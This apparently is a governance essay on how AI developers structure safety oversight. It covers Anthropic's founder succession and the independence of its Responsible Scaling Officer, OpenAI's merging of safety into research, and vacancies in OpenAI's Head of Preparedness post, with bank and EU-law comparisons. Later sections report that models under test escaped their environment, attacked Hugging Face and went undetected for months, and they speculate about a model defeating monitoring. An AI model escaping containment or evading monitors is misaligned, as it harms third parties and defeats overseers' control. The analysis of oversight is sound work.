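The S-1 contains a succession rule for control of the company. Lichtenberg explains that the Class F share ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes.

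In one hypothetical scenario, four of the seven founders, including Amodei and Kaplan, have left the LLC by early 2031. A hired chief executive runs Anthropic, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is a respected engineer who was never a founder.

The founders' share still carries 50.1 percent of the vote. At the listing, four founders had to agree on how to use it, and now two are enough. The first departures have increased each remaining founder's power but not the Trust's.

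On March 1 another founder leaves, and the 90 days begin. The two remaining founders must now agree with each other, but they disagree about a board candidate, so the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. If Class A shareholders favor the candidate by 60 to 40, the candidate wins with 60 percent of the total, and public shareholders have decided an election in which their votes would not have counted five years earlier.

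The two founders also have a reason to hurry. If they settled their differences before the end of May and the employees voted with them, they could presumably still overrule the Trust. After May they would lose that chance permanently, unless a third founder returned in time.

The share lapses on May 30. The Trust still elects four of the seven directors, and the Class A shareholders presumably elect the other three. The founders can no longer join with the employees against the Trust, though the Trust has received no new share. Mowshowitz probably means this when he writes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

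Suppose that in April the RSO refuses to approve a model, and the chief executive decides to appoint someone else. The succession rule would not apply, because it covers votes and directors. Anthropic has specified to the day when the founders lose control of the vote, but it has no published rule for replacing the RSO. Its policy does not require the chief executive to ask the board or inform the Trust, although the trustees would probably hear about the decision at their next regular briefing on risk. If they objected, they could work through the directors they had elected, but the new RSO might have approved the model by then.

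### Should a chief executive be able to dismiss the overseer?

An overseer whom the chief executive can dismiss is in a weak position even if never dismissed. An RSO who expects to lose the post over a refusal may refuse only in the clearest cases and approve the doubtful ones. The chief executive can also avoid refusals by appointing someone who seldom refuses. An outsider would not see a conflict in either case, because the record would show only that the two had agreed.

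Chief executives can reasonably reply that they need officers they trust, because they share unfinished plans and bad news with them. If the board imposes an officer, colleagues can work around that person by sharing little information or sharing it late. A company also has to be able to replace oversight officers who are incompetent, or so cautious that they block models for no good reason. The paper on mission guardians that Fortune reported in June makes a related argument about bodies like the Trust, that Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's because investors had a way to remove the guardians.

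The events of November 2023 at OpenAI partly support each side. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Yet most of the directors who dismissed him soon lost their seats. Overseers who lose the confidence of staff and investors can therefore be unable to use their formal powers, as the reply predicts. But if a board could not enforce its decision against a popular chief executive, an officer who reports to that chief executive has little hope of doing so without protection.

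The need for trust is a good argument for letting the chief executive choose the officer, or at least reject a candidate, but a much weaker one for letting the chief executive remove the officer without the board's consent. A chief executive who wants to dismiss an overseer usually disagrees with that overseer, and the post exists so that such disagreements affect decisions. Requiring the board's consent would not protect an incompetent officer, because the chief executive could explain the problem to the directors.

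### Two protections in European law

European law has two tested ways to protect an officer whose job is to raise objections. Neither covers AI safety posts, but a developer could copy either into its own policy.

Under Article 76 of the EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk management without the prior approval of the "management body in its supervisory function". At a bank with two boards, this means the supervisory board. At a bank with one board, it means the directors in their role of overseeing the managers. The head of risk must also be able to go to that body directly when necessary. Managers must therefore convince people outside management before removing the head of risk, though the directive does not limit the reasons for a removal.

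The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires many organizations that handle personal data to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and monitors whether they follow it. Article 38 bars the organization from dismissing or penalizing the officer for performing these tasks, and from instructing the officer on how to perform them. The organization may still dismiss the officer for an unrelated reason, without anyone's prior approval.

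Employers and officers can dispute the reason for a dismissal, as happened at the German company Leistritz. It dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, saying it was moving the work to an outside provider as part of a reorganization. German law is stricter than the GDPR and requires just cause for dismissal. In 2022, almost four years after the dismissal, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may add such protection, provided that an employer can still remove an officer who lacks the necessary qualifications or fails to carry out the tasks.

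Under a rule like the one for banks, a chief executive who wanted to dismiss an RSO for refusing to approve a model would have to go to the directors first. The RSO would stay in office while they considered the matter, so the refusal would stand. Under a rule like the GDPR's, the chief executive could dismiss the RSO and appoint a successor the same day. The RSO would then have to prove the real motive in court, and the model might be on sale for years before the court decided.

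The motive for a dismissal would also be unusually hard to prove for an AI safety post. A data protection officer can often point to a law that the company was about to break, but an RSO mostly makes judgment calls. A chief executive can honestly say that the RSO was dismissed for poor judgment, even when the only example is the refusal.

The GDPR's rule has two advantages over the rule for banks. It covers penalties short of dismissal, such as a smaller bonus or a lost promotion, which a chief executive could use to pressure an RSO without going to the board. It also applies when the board agrees with the chief executive, whereas the rule for banks depends on the quality of the directors who must give their approval. At Anthropic, the Trust would choose most of these directors, if it keeps its seats filled. At OpenAI, approval from the foundation's board would be a weaker safeguard if more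 of its members also sat on the company's board.

A developer adopting the rule for banks would have to decide what counts as a removal. Even if OpenAI promised not to remove a SAG member without the SSC's approval, its leadership could still let the member's one-year term expire. The SSC would also need a say in reappointments.

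## When the safety post is combined with an executive post

Rules on dismissal protect an overseer from pressure by other people, but not from the competing demands of a second job. Both known holders of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) post have also held executive posts. Sam McCandlish was chief technology officer, and his successor, Jared Kaplan, is chief science officer.

In a dual role, one person holds both an oversight post and an executive post with research or commercial goals. Anthropic's RSO fits this definition exactly, because the RSO approves decisions on models that their own staff may have built. OpenAI's case is less direct. In July 2026 it made Mia Glaese vice president of research and safety, a new post that its April 2025 Preparedness Framework does not mention. The post carries no vote on releases, but Glaese manages the people who test the models and write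 up the results.

### How OpenAI put safety under research

Until July, two people led the work that Glaese now oversees. Glaese herself was vice president of research and head of alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and Johannes Heidecke was head of safety systems. Heidecke had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and took over safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to co-found the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

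In the second week of July, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Glaese. Heidecke told staff the same week that he was leaving. Maxwell Zeff, who broke the story for Wired, reports that the reorganization came before the departure but does not say that one caused the other.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
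| Alignment | Glaese | Glaese |
| Safety systems | Heidecke | Saachi Jain, as interim head, who reports to Glaese |
| Lowest manager in charge of both | Not reported | Glaese |

Glaese in turn reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary critical of the change. In August, an OpenAI spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The people who study the dangers OpenAI tracks most closely therefore ultimately report to the head of research.

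OpenAI's decision to place its safety organization under a research lead may have been a smaller change than it looks. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that it was the second such move in less than two years. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

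Chen gave speed as the reason, writing that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. In a statement to Wired, he added that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This suggests that safety staff had joined those decisions too late under the old arrangement. In the passages Wired quoted, Chen did not explain who would speak for safety if Glaese's research goals conflicted with her safety duties.

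In the week of the memo, OpenAI had just launched GPT-5.6, then its most capable model for agentic coding, and had said that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier ones. Someone in Glaese's position has to want such a model to succeed and also want the tests to find whatever is wrong with it.

### What the second job adds

The usual argument for a dual role starts with the authority that an executive post gives the RSO. The RSO may have to refuse to approve a model that colleagues have spent months building, and a chief science officer is used to telling those colleagues what to do. But McCandlish and Kaplan also have authority as co-founders, which they would keep if they worked only as RSO. Anthropic's experience therefore can't show how much of an RSO's authority comes from the executive job.

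At OpenAI, the merger gave Glaese more authority but may not have given any to Jain, the head of safety systems. Jain normally has to persuade Glaese, a vice president who also has research goals, before an objection reaches Chen. Glaese's support gives the objection more weight than Heidecke could have given it, but the objection may not reach Chen if Glaese disagrees.

Combining the posts also gives the safety lead earlier information, and OpenAI's reasoning on this point is strong. A team that hears about a model two weeks before its launch can't finish a three-week test in time. A research executive knows which models are in training, when they will be ready and which early results look strange. Anthropic's RSO benefits in the same way, because a chief science officer is among the first to know that a riskier internal model exists.

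However, an overseer can hear about research early without running it. A developer could give a separate safety officer the right to attend research meetings and see training results as they come in. An officer who also runs research can even hear less, because an engineer may hesitate to bring bad news to the person who set the deadline.

Safety work also competes with research for staff and computing power, as monitoring Astra showed at OpenAI. An executive who controls both budgets can move computing power to monitoring in an afternoon, and back just as quickly, while a separate head of safety would have to ask for it. At Anthropic, an RSO who runs research has to judge whether he has taken enough resources from his own projects to carry out the policy.

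The dual role helps with all three, most clearly with information. But a developer could also provide them by giving the officer high rank, access to research and a protected budget, without making the officer accountable for the success of the research.

### What the second job costs

The main objection to combining the posts is that the same person who wants a model to go ahead also judges whether it may. For a research executive, this conflict may be stronger when the decision is about using a model inside the company than when it is about a public launch. Someone else is mostly responsible for the revenue from a launch, but a new model that researchers can use immediately speeds up the executive's own work.

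Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a good example. Once it meets that threshold, Anthropic plans, among other steps, to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by employees or models. An RSO who is also chief science officer helps decide whether his own field needs this much surveillance yet.

Anthropic nevertheless told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, so the dual role evidently did not stop the company from reaching an inconvenient conclusion. This is only one case, and the public record does not show whether the RSO argued for the finding, resisted it or accepted it.

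Splitting the jobs would remove the part of the conflict that comes from being responsible for research results, because the RSO would no longer have to answer for missed deadlines, idle researchers or a rival's better model. A financial motive to approve a model would remain if a co-founder gave up the executive job to work only as RSO, since they would still own shares in Anthropic.

Separating the two posts would also bring disagreements into the open. Suppose OpenAI's safety staff want to repeat a test that gave an odd result, but the research staff think the first result is good enough. If different executives lead the two groups, one of them has to give way or take the dispute to a superior. Glaese leads both groups, so she can settle it herself. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would still get a report on the model, but it might never learn that anyone had wanted a second test.

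Anthropic keeps more of this friction, since the chief executive must also approve, but both approvers then want the company's research to succeed.

Critics also warn that a single departure can empty two posts. In Anthropic's one known change of RSO, McCandlish gave up the safety post but kept his executive post. A dual role makes succession easier when the holder drops only one job, but harder when the holder leaves the company. If Kaplan left, Anthropic would need a new chief science officer and a new RSO at the same time. The lack of a chief science officer would disrupt daily work immediately, while the lack of an RSO might attract little attention until a model or a Risk Report needed approval.

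The merger helped when Heidecke left, because his departure left only one post vacant and Glaese was there to supervise his interim replacement. But it also made OpenAI more dependent on Glaese while the company was losing others who knew the work. Sandhini Agarwal, who led SAG in 2025, left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, announced his exit the same month. If Glaese leaves next, OpenAI will have to replace a research executive and the head of its safety organization at the same time, with fewer experienced insiders to choose from.

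A dual role also leaves the RSO less time to read long Risk Reports critically. The RSO can delegate daily work to someone like the Head of Responsible Scaling whom Anthropic planned to hire, but an RSO who delegates most of it knows less when they have to decide.

### Who hears a complaint about the RSO

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic thinks a research team skipped a required test. If the RSO also runs research, taking this to the RSO would mean reporting the team to the executive in charge of it.

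Reports at Anthropic went by default to McCandlish, then the Responsible Scaling Officer, but since at least 2024 staff who did not trust that officer with a report have been able to take it to the board. The director who handled such reports was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. When outsiders pointed out that it would be difficult to complain to her about him, an employee offered to suggest adding another director.

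Anthropic published its noncompliance reporting policy in December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that campaigns for better whistleblowing systems at AI companies, noted that Anthropic was the second major AI company to publish such a policy, after OpenAI. Staff could report anonymously through an outside company's system. Reports went to the RSO, whom AIWI identified as Kaplan, except for reports about the RSO's own behavior, which went to the president. Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and published the revision on March 24. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

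Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can still bypass the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) by taking a report to an executive outside the RSO's chain of command. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

The board usually hears about other complaints later, through a quarterly update on all reports of possible violations, including those the company could not substantiate. If the company substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly.

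The engineer can therefore avoid the RSO, but a director may not hear of the case for up to three months, because a skipped test concerns the conduct of a research team, even if the RSO manages that team in his other job. If the engineer adds that the RSO knew the test had been skipped and allowed it, the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, and a director must receive it at once. The dual role makes these two kinds of complaint hard to distinguish, because it may be unclear whether the RSO acted as overseer or as head of research.

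The rule also does not specify which director must receive the report, so an executive with a seat on the board would qualify. Dario Amodei is a director, so he could receive a complaint that the RSO had wrongly approved a Risk Report, even though he would have approved the same Risk Report himself. Requiring a director who is not an executive would prevent this.

Fear of retaliation may matter more than the list of recipients. AIWI reports that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported a problem inside their company. That figure is less alarming given that most whistleblowers report internally first. In 2021, 75 percent of those in successful SEC cases had done so. Anthropic promises to protect people who report, but an RSO who also runs research can affect a researcher's projects and promotion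 more easily than a full-time RSO could.

### Evidence from banks

Banks have employed officers to restrain their colleagues for much longer than AI developers have, and economists have studied whether those officers make a difference. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli examined data from 1995 to 2010 on just over 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks.

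They gave each company a yearly score for the strength and independence of its risk management. The score was higher if the company had a chief risk officer, if that officer was an executive and among the five best-paid, and if the officer's pay was high compared with the chief executive's. It also reflected how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Their main measure of risk was "tail risk", a company's average stock return on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year (about 13 days).

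During the financial crisis, companies with higher pre-crisis scores had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets in the next. Using the previous year's score helps rule out losses having changed the score, but the association could still arise because cautious chief executives both hire strong risk officers and take fewer risks.

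In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) compared US banks by whom the chief risk officer reported to. In the crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had higher stock returns and return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results. The banks that had their risk officer report to the board may have differed in other ways, and the study covers only one crisis.

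Defenders of Anthropic's arrangement could cite Ellul and Yerramilli, since their score rewards rank and Anthropic's RSO is senior. But the score gave a bank no credit for having its risk officer also run lending or trading, so the study offers little support for having a safety officer also run a research department. Aebi and colleagues give a reason to doubt OpenAI's arrangement, in which the head of safety systems reports to a research executive, and to let that officer, or Anthropic's RSO, report to the board.

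European bank regulators have separated the two jobs. The article of the 2013 directive that protects a bank's head of risk from removal also requires this person to be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for risk. A smaller or simpler bank may give the task to another senior person only if there is no conflict of interest.

The results of the bank studies transfer less well to AI developers than this design does. Both studies judged success largely by returns to shareholders, who lose money when a bank takes foolish risks. The worst harm from an AI model would fall mostly on people who own no shares in the developer. A safety officer who rightly delayed a model might lower the share price and so look like a failure by these measures. There are also too few leading AI developers for a comparison of this kind.

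Bank risk officers can also learn from decades of loan defaults, whereas an RSO has to judge models unlike any before them. Few people outside research leadership may know enough to do that well. The case for a dual role is therefore stronger at an AI developer than at a bank, at least until more people have the expertise.

### The X-FAB test for a second job

A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice offers a way to decide which second jobs are acceptable. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a data protection officer to have other duties if they do not create a conflict of interest. X-FAB Dresden, a German chipmaker, had an officer who also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. Thuringia's state data protection authority objected to the combination, the company dismissed him from the data protection post in December 2017, and he sued.

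On February 9, 2023, the court ruled that a conflict may exist when the officer's other duties include deciding the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because the officer would then have to review his own decisions. National courts must apply this test case by case, considering the organization's structure and internal rules. That June, Germany's Federal Labour Court applied it and sided with X-FAB. A works council decides what personal data it asks the employer for and how it will use them, so its chair generally cannot also be the data protection officer.

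The test concerns powers rather than motives, so X-FAB did not have to prove that its officer had favored the works council or done his job badly. This makes the test easier to apply than the GDPR's rule on dismissal.

The ruling does not apply to AI safety posts, but a developer could adopt a similar rule barring anyone who decides the objectives and methods of model development from holding an oversight post. A chief technology officer or chief science officer would almost certainly be ineligible. Glaese would also be ineligible if OpenAI extended the rule to the people who manage its safety testing, and Jain would then have to report to someone outside research. A general counsel would probably be eligible but might not understand the tests.

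Such a rule would not exclude everyone who knows the models well, because it would apply only to the jobs people hold now. McCandlish could have met it in October 2024 by giving up the job of chief technology officer instead of the RSO post.

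## A post that changed hands and stood empty: OpenAI's Head of Preparedness

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe and to plan protections in time. Three people have led the team since, each for less than a year, and it had no leader for more than ten months. OpenAI kept testing, classifying and releasing models throughout that period, so the case is the closest thing to a public experiment on what a company loses when a safety post is vacant.

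### Three heads and a ten-month vacancy

Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was OpenAI's first Head of Preparedness. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning. A former senior employee anonymously told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that Madry had at one point been "the only person in there with a safety-focused role who was empowered". This is one person's account and may be exaggerated, but OpenAI could not have passed that kind of standing on to his successor with the job.

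Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the same month, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the team's daily operations. Around March 24, 2025, Candela left the post to write code again on an OpenAI team that applies AI to health care, calling himself an intern. OpenAI did not name a successor. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group" (SAG) and that several teams now shared the rest of the preparedness work. Sandhini Agarwal had led SAG since about mid-February, so OpenAI had probably begun this reorganization before Candela left.

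On December 27, 2025, nine months after Candela's move, chief executive Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness. *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the job paid $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman wrote that OpenAI was good at measuring what its models could do but now needed "more nuanced understanding and measurement" of how people could abuse those abilities.

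Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, got the job in February 2026. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. About five months later, Scandinaro moved to narrower work on the implications of self-improving AI.

| Period | Head of Preparedness | Length | How it ended |
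|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | At least seven months | OpenAI moved him to AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to about March 24, 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | About eight months | He moved to health-care applications |
| Late March 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody | More than ten months | OpenAI hired Scandinaro |
| February to about the end of July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Five to six months | He moved to self-improving AI |
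| From August 2026 | OpenAI's statement that month named nobody | | |

In the sixteen months from Candela's departure to the end of July 2026, the post had a holder for less than six.

### The dispute over July 2026

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Days before that, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company had also just placed its safety organization under a research executive.

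OpenAI denied the report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story by then.

The two sides agree that separate senior people now lead on biology and on cybersecurity. OpenAI says that both, like the leader for AI self-improvement, report to Saachi Jain. The two sides disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. In the statement quoted by The Next Web, the spokesperson did not name Scandinaro or anyone else as the team's head, so it was unclear from the statement whether the post still existed.

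Part of the disagreement may be about wording. If the same staff run the same tests under three leaders, OpenAI can call them the Preparedness team and a reporter can call the team disbanded. In April 2025, OpenAI had also described the work as spread across several teams, and it still recruited a head that winter. For key-person dependence, the team's name matters less than who must consider all the dangers together. By OpenAI's account, Jain is the first person up the reporting line who is responsible for all three areas, and Jain also runs the rest of safety systems.

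OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The Next Web makes the good argument that warnings filed with a central team can go unheeded, whereas specialists who sit beside the engineers can get a problem fixed. But those specialists also work inside the teams that want to ship the model, and a biologist and a security expert may each assume that the other is watching a danger that falls between their fields.

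### What the framework asked of the team

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), gave the Preparedness team many duties, including keeping a "Scorecard" that rated the company's models in four areas of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The team also had to look for dangers that nobody had listed yet. On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced this version with one that assigns no duties to a Preparedness team.

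| Task | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Preparedness team | "Our team", not further identified |
| Report the results | Preparedness team, every month, to SAG, the leadership and the board | A report to SAG on each covered model, with no named author |
| Forecast new dangers | Preparedness team | No named team; SAG recommends changes that future models are likely to need |
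| Request an urgent review | Preparedness team | "We" |
| Judge the evidence and recommend action | SAG | SAG, which also approves the descriptions of how harm could occur and settles which models the framework covers |
| Make the final decision | The chief executive or a designated person | The same |
| Oversee the decision | The board receives documents without asking and can reverse a decision | The board's Safety and Security Committee can require reports; the board can reverse a decision |

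Neither version of the framework specifically assigns a duty to the head of the team. Under the 2023 version, the head was presumably responsible for the team's duties, including the monthly report. After April 15, 2025, the framework required nothing of a Head of Preparedness, so a vacancy could no longer cause a breach of it. The vacancy could have caused a breach only during the three weeks between Candela's departure and the new version. OpenAI's spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing that version.

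SAG and the chief executive kept their roles, and SAG gained some responsibilities. The fact that OpenAI's release procedure survived the vacancy therefore tells us about SAG's written role, but much less about the Head of Preparedness, whose role OpenAI had removed from the text.

The most important loss was the monthly report. The team had to send it to the board even when no launch was near, which gave the team a regular way to tell the directors about worrying trends. The 2025 version ties most required reports to launches, so an analyst who notices something in a month without one has no set document to put it in. OpenAI also replaced the yearly safety drills, which the team had managed, with continuous attempts by testers to break its safeguards.

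AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 text as better structured than the previous version and praises it for addressing misaligned models used inside the company, but also calls the framework "underspecified and totally inadequate".

When OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025, it described a bigger job than the framework did. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the new head would develop threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm), run tests, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release. Under the framework, decisions on safeguards and releases belong to SAG and the leadership.

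OpenAI may have meant the head only to prepare this work for SAG. But any real authority Scandinaro had over safeguards came from a job description and Altman's support, and OpenAI could withdraw both without revising the framework. The team's duties under the 2023 version had more protection, because OpenAI could remove them only by changing a public document after a review by SAG.

OpenAI did not restore the team's duties in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Under that framework, SAG and outside experts make the recommendations that support a decision to accept a model's risk. OpenAI (2026) stated at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

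### What OpenAI did while the post was empty

While the post was vacant, OpenAI continued to test models, submit the results to SAG, classify the models and publish system cards. The list below gives the main classifications and warnings from that period, and one release that had no system card.

| Date | Model or warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 14, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | No system card; OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model |
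| April 16, 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | SAG found that neither reached High in any category |
| June 2025 | Warning about biology | OpenAI announced that its models were approaching High and described stronger safeguards |
| July 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High for biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| August 5, 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download | SAG found that it did not reach High, even after OpenAI trained a version to be dangerous |
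| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5's reasoning model | High for biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| December 2025 | Warning about cybersecurity | OpenAI announced that upcoming models could reach High |

About the time Scandinaro arrived, OpenAI also disclosed that a new coding model had reached High for cybersecurity.

The ChatGPT agent decision is the strongest evidence in favor of the procedure. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. If OpenAI had become less cautious after losing its head of preparedness, it could have used that uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. OpenAI later wrote in the Frontier Governance Framework that its practice has been to treat models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

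During the same period, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Obsolete reported. The 2025 framework had dropped a promise to test versions of a model specially trained to perform better in risky fields such as bioengineering. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson suggested that this was not a fair description.

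The vacancy does not explain these problems, which seem to have begun before it. The report on testing time appeared about two weeks after Candela left, so it probably describes changes that had started under him. He was also still head in February 2025, when OpenAI released its deep research tool weeks before publishing the safety report.

### Did the safeguard survive?

The framework appears to have worked without a head. SAG kept reviewing models, and some of the resulting classifications were stricter than the evidence required. OpenAI also remained cautious after the team's reported end. About a week later, on August 6, 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

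As a precaution, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. When it prepared to release Astra, it restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a limited group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026).

However, OpenAI had other experienced people during the 2025 vacancy. Johannes Heidecke ran safety systems throughout it, and Agarwal led SAG for at least the early part. Either of them could have supplied the knowledge and standing that the missing head would have brought, in which case the safeguard still depended on individuals. Both left in July 2026, before OpenAI made the Astra decision, so that decision is better evidence for a role-based safeguard than anything from 2025. But the attack on Hugging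 Face had just frightened the company, and staff who have recently seen a model escape need less persuading to slow down. OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision.

The other interpretation is that the reviews continued but nobody had an overview of them. Altman's explanation for the job advertisement gives this some support. He said OpenAI needed to understand misuse better after the post had been empty for nine months, though any job advertisement has to explain why the company needs someone. A former employee also told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was hard to know what OpenAI had promised and who was working on it, but that complaint may date from before the vacancy.

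A scenario in the 2023 framework is stronger evidence. In it, the Preparedness team discovers a better prompting technique and calculates that a model still in training will reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in six months. The team asks for an urgent review, SAG and the chief executive agree, and OpenAI does not continue training until it has protections in place.

In August 2026 OpenAI faced almost this situation, but its public account mentions no such forecast. It attributes the finding to tests from "the past few days", and OpenAI then had to pause the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Staff may have predicted the result privately. The 2025 framework still refers to models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical, but it no longer assigns the prediction to a named team.

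OpenAI also seems to have missed its own schedule for preparing for such a model. In the 2025 framework, it wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On August 18 it was still promising a revision, and when it designated Astra as Critical on September 1, its announcement linked to the April 2025 version. The update was an expectation, not a binding commitment, and it is difficult to write rules for a kind of model that does not exist yet. Still, this sort of task tends to be delayed when everyone shares responsibility for it.

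The 2025 framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Yet OpenAI continued some training of Astra in mid-August. The halt should have applied only if "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the Critical level, and outsiders do not know who decided that it does not.

The escape that led to the Hugging Face attack exposed a different kind of gap, because it happened during testing and most of the steps in the 2025 framework prepare for a release. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored all training and other use of its models with tools, because it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The Next Web reports that the breakout went undetected for months. If so, much of it probably took place while Scandinaro was head, and filling the post had not been enough to close the gap. He had been there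 only a few months, and nothing in the framework made him responsible for the problem.

The evidence suggests that the review of each model before release survived the vacancy well, because the framework assigned it to SAG and it had to be done before launch. Forecasting, planning for the next level of danger and watching for risks during testing look weaker. OpenAI had stopped assigning most of that work to a named team, and it had no launch deadline. The same weakness appeared under Scandinaro, which suggests that the lack of assigned duties mattered at least as much as the vacancy.

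### What would settle the question

OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could test this conclusion. The 2025 framework commits it to documenting the reports that go to SAG and SAG's decisions and reasons. Someone with access to these files could compare how often SAG asked for deeper investigation or better safeguards, and how often the leadership rejected its advice, in Candela's last months, during the vacancy and under Scandinaro. If SAG asked for much less during the vacancy, even though the models were becoming more dangerous, the head had probably been raising questions that nobody else did. The comparison would be imperfect, because OpenAI changed the framework three weeks into the vacancy.

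The files might also show who analyzed risks that span several subjects. An important example from the 2025 framework is a model that is good at hacking and can also work alone for long periods. Such a model might defeat OpenAI's monitoring, and the company could then lose track of every other danger. If staff studied this combination during the vacancy and recommended wider monitoring, someone was considering the risks together and the leadership may have failed to act. If the first serious analysis came after the attack on Hugging Face, probably no team had taken responsibility for it.

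Scandinaro's arrival and departure offer another test. The organization had gone ten months without a head when he joined, so any forecasts, tests or threat models that began in the spring of 2026 and stopped in August would be a fair measure of what he added. The date of the first internal prediction that Astra might reach Critical would be especially useful, because a date in March or April would suggest he had restored the early warning the 2023 framework required.

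The Next Web suggests a test for outsiders: whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers it. OpenAI did announce its August slowdown. But this test covers only pauses that happen, and a missing head of preparedness would matter most when a pause was needed and nobody asked for one. Employees are better placed to notice such a case, because the 2025 framework lets them request a summary of a model's test results and SAG's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive.

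## Acting officers and fallback rules

When OpenAI had no Head of Preparedness, releases went ahead because the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive already had the authority to handle them. Anthropic would have more difficulty without a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Its policy requires both the RSO and the chief executive to approve each Risk Report, so it is unclear whether anyone can approve one while the RSO post is empty.

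A fallback rule has to specify in advance who steps in as acting officer when the holder of an oversight post is absent, which of the holder's powers the acting officer gets, how long the arrangement may last, and what happens to a decision that only the holder could approve.

An acting officer's powers affect how long they can safely serve. An officer limited to routine work can stay for months without much danger, but during that time the company can't release a model that needs the post holder's approval. Giving the acting officer full powers lets them approve the model, but after a year they are in effect a permanent holder whom nobody formally chose.

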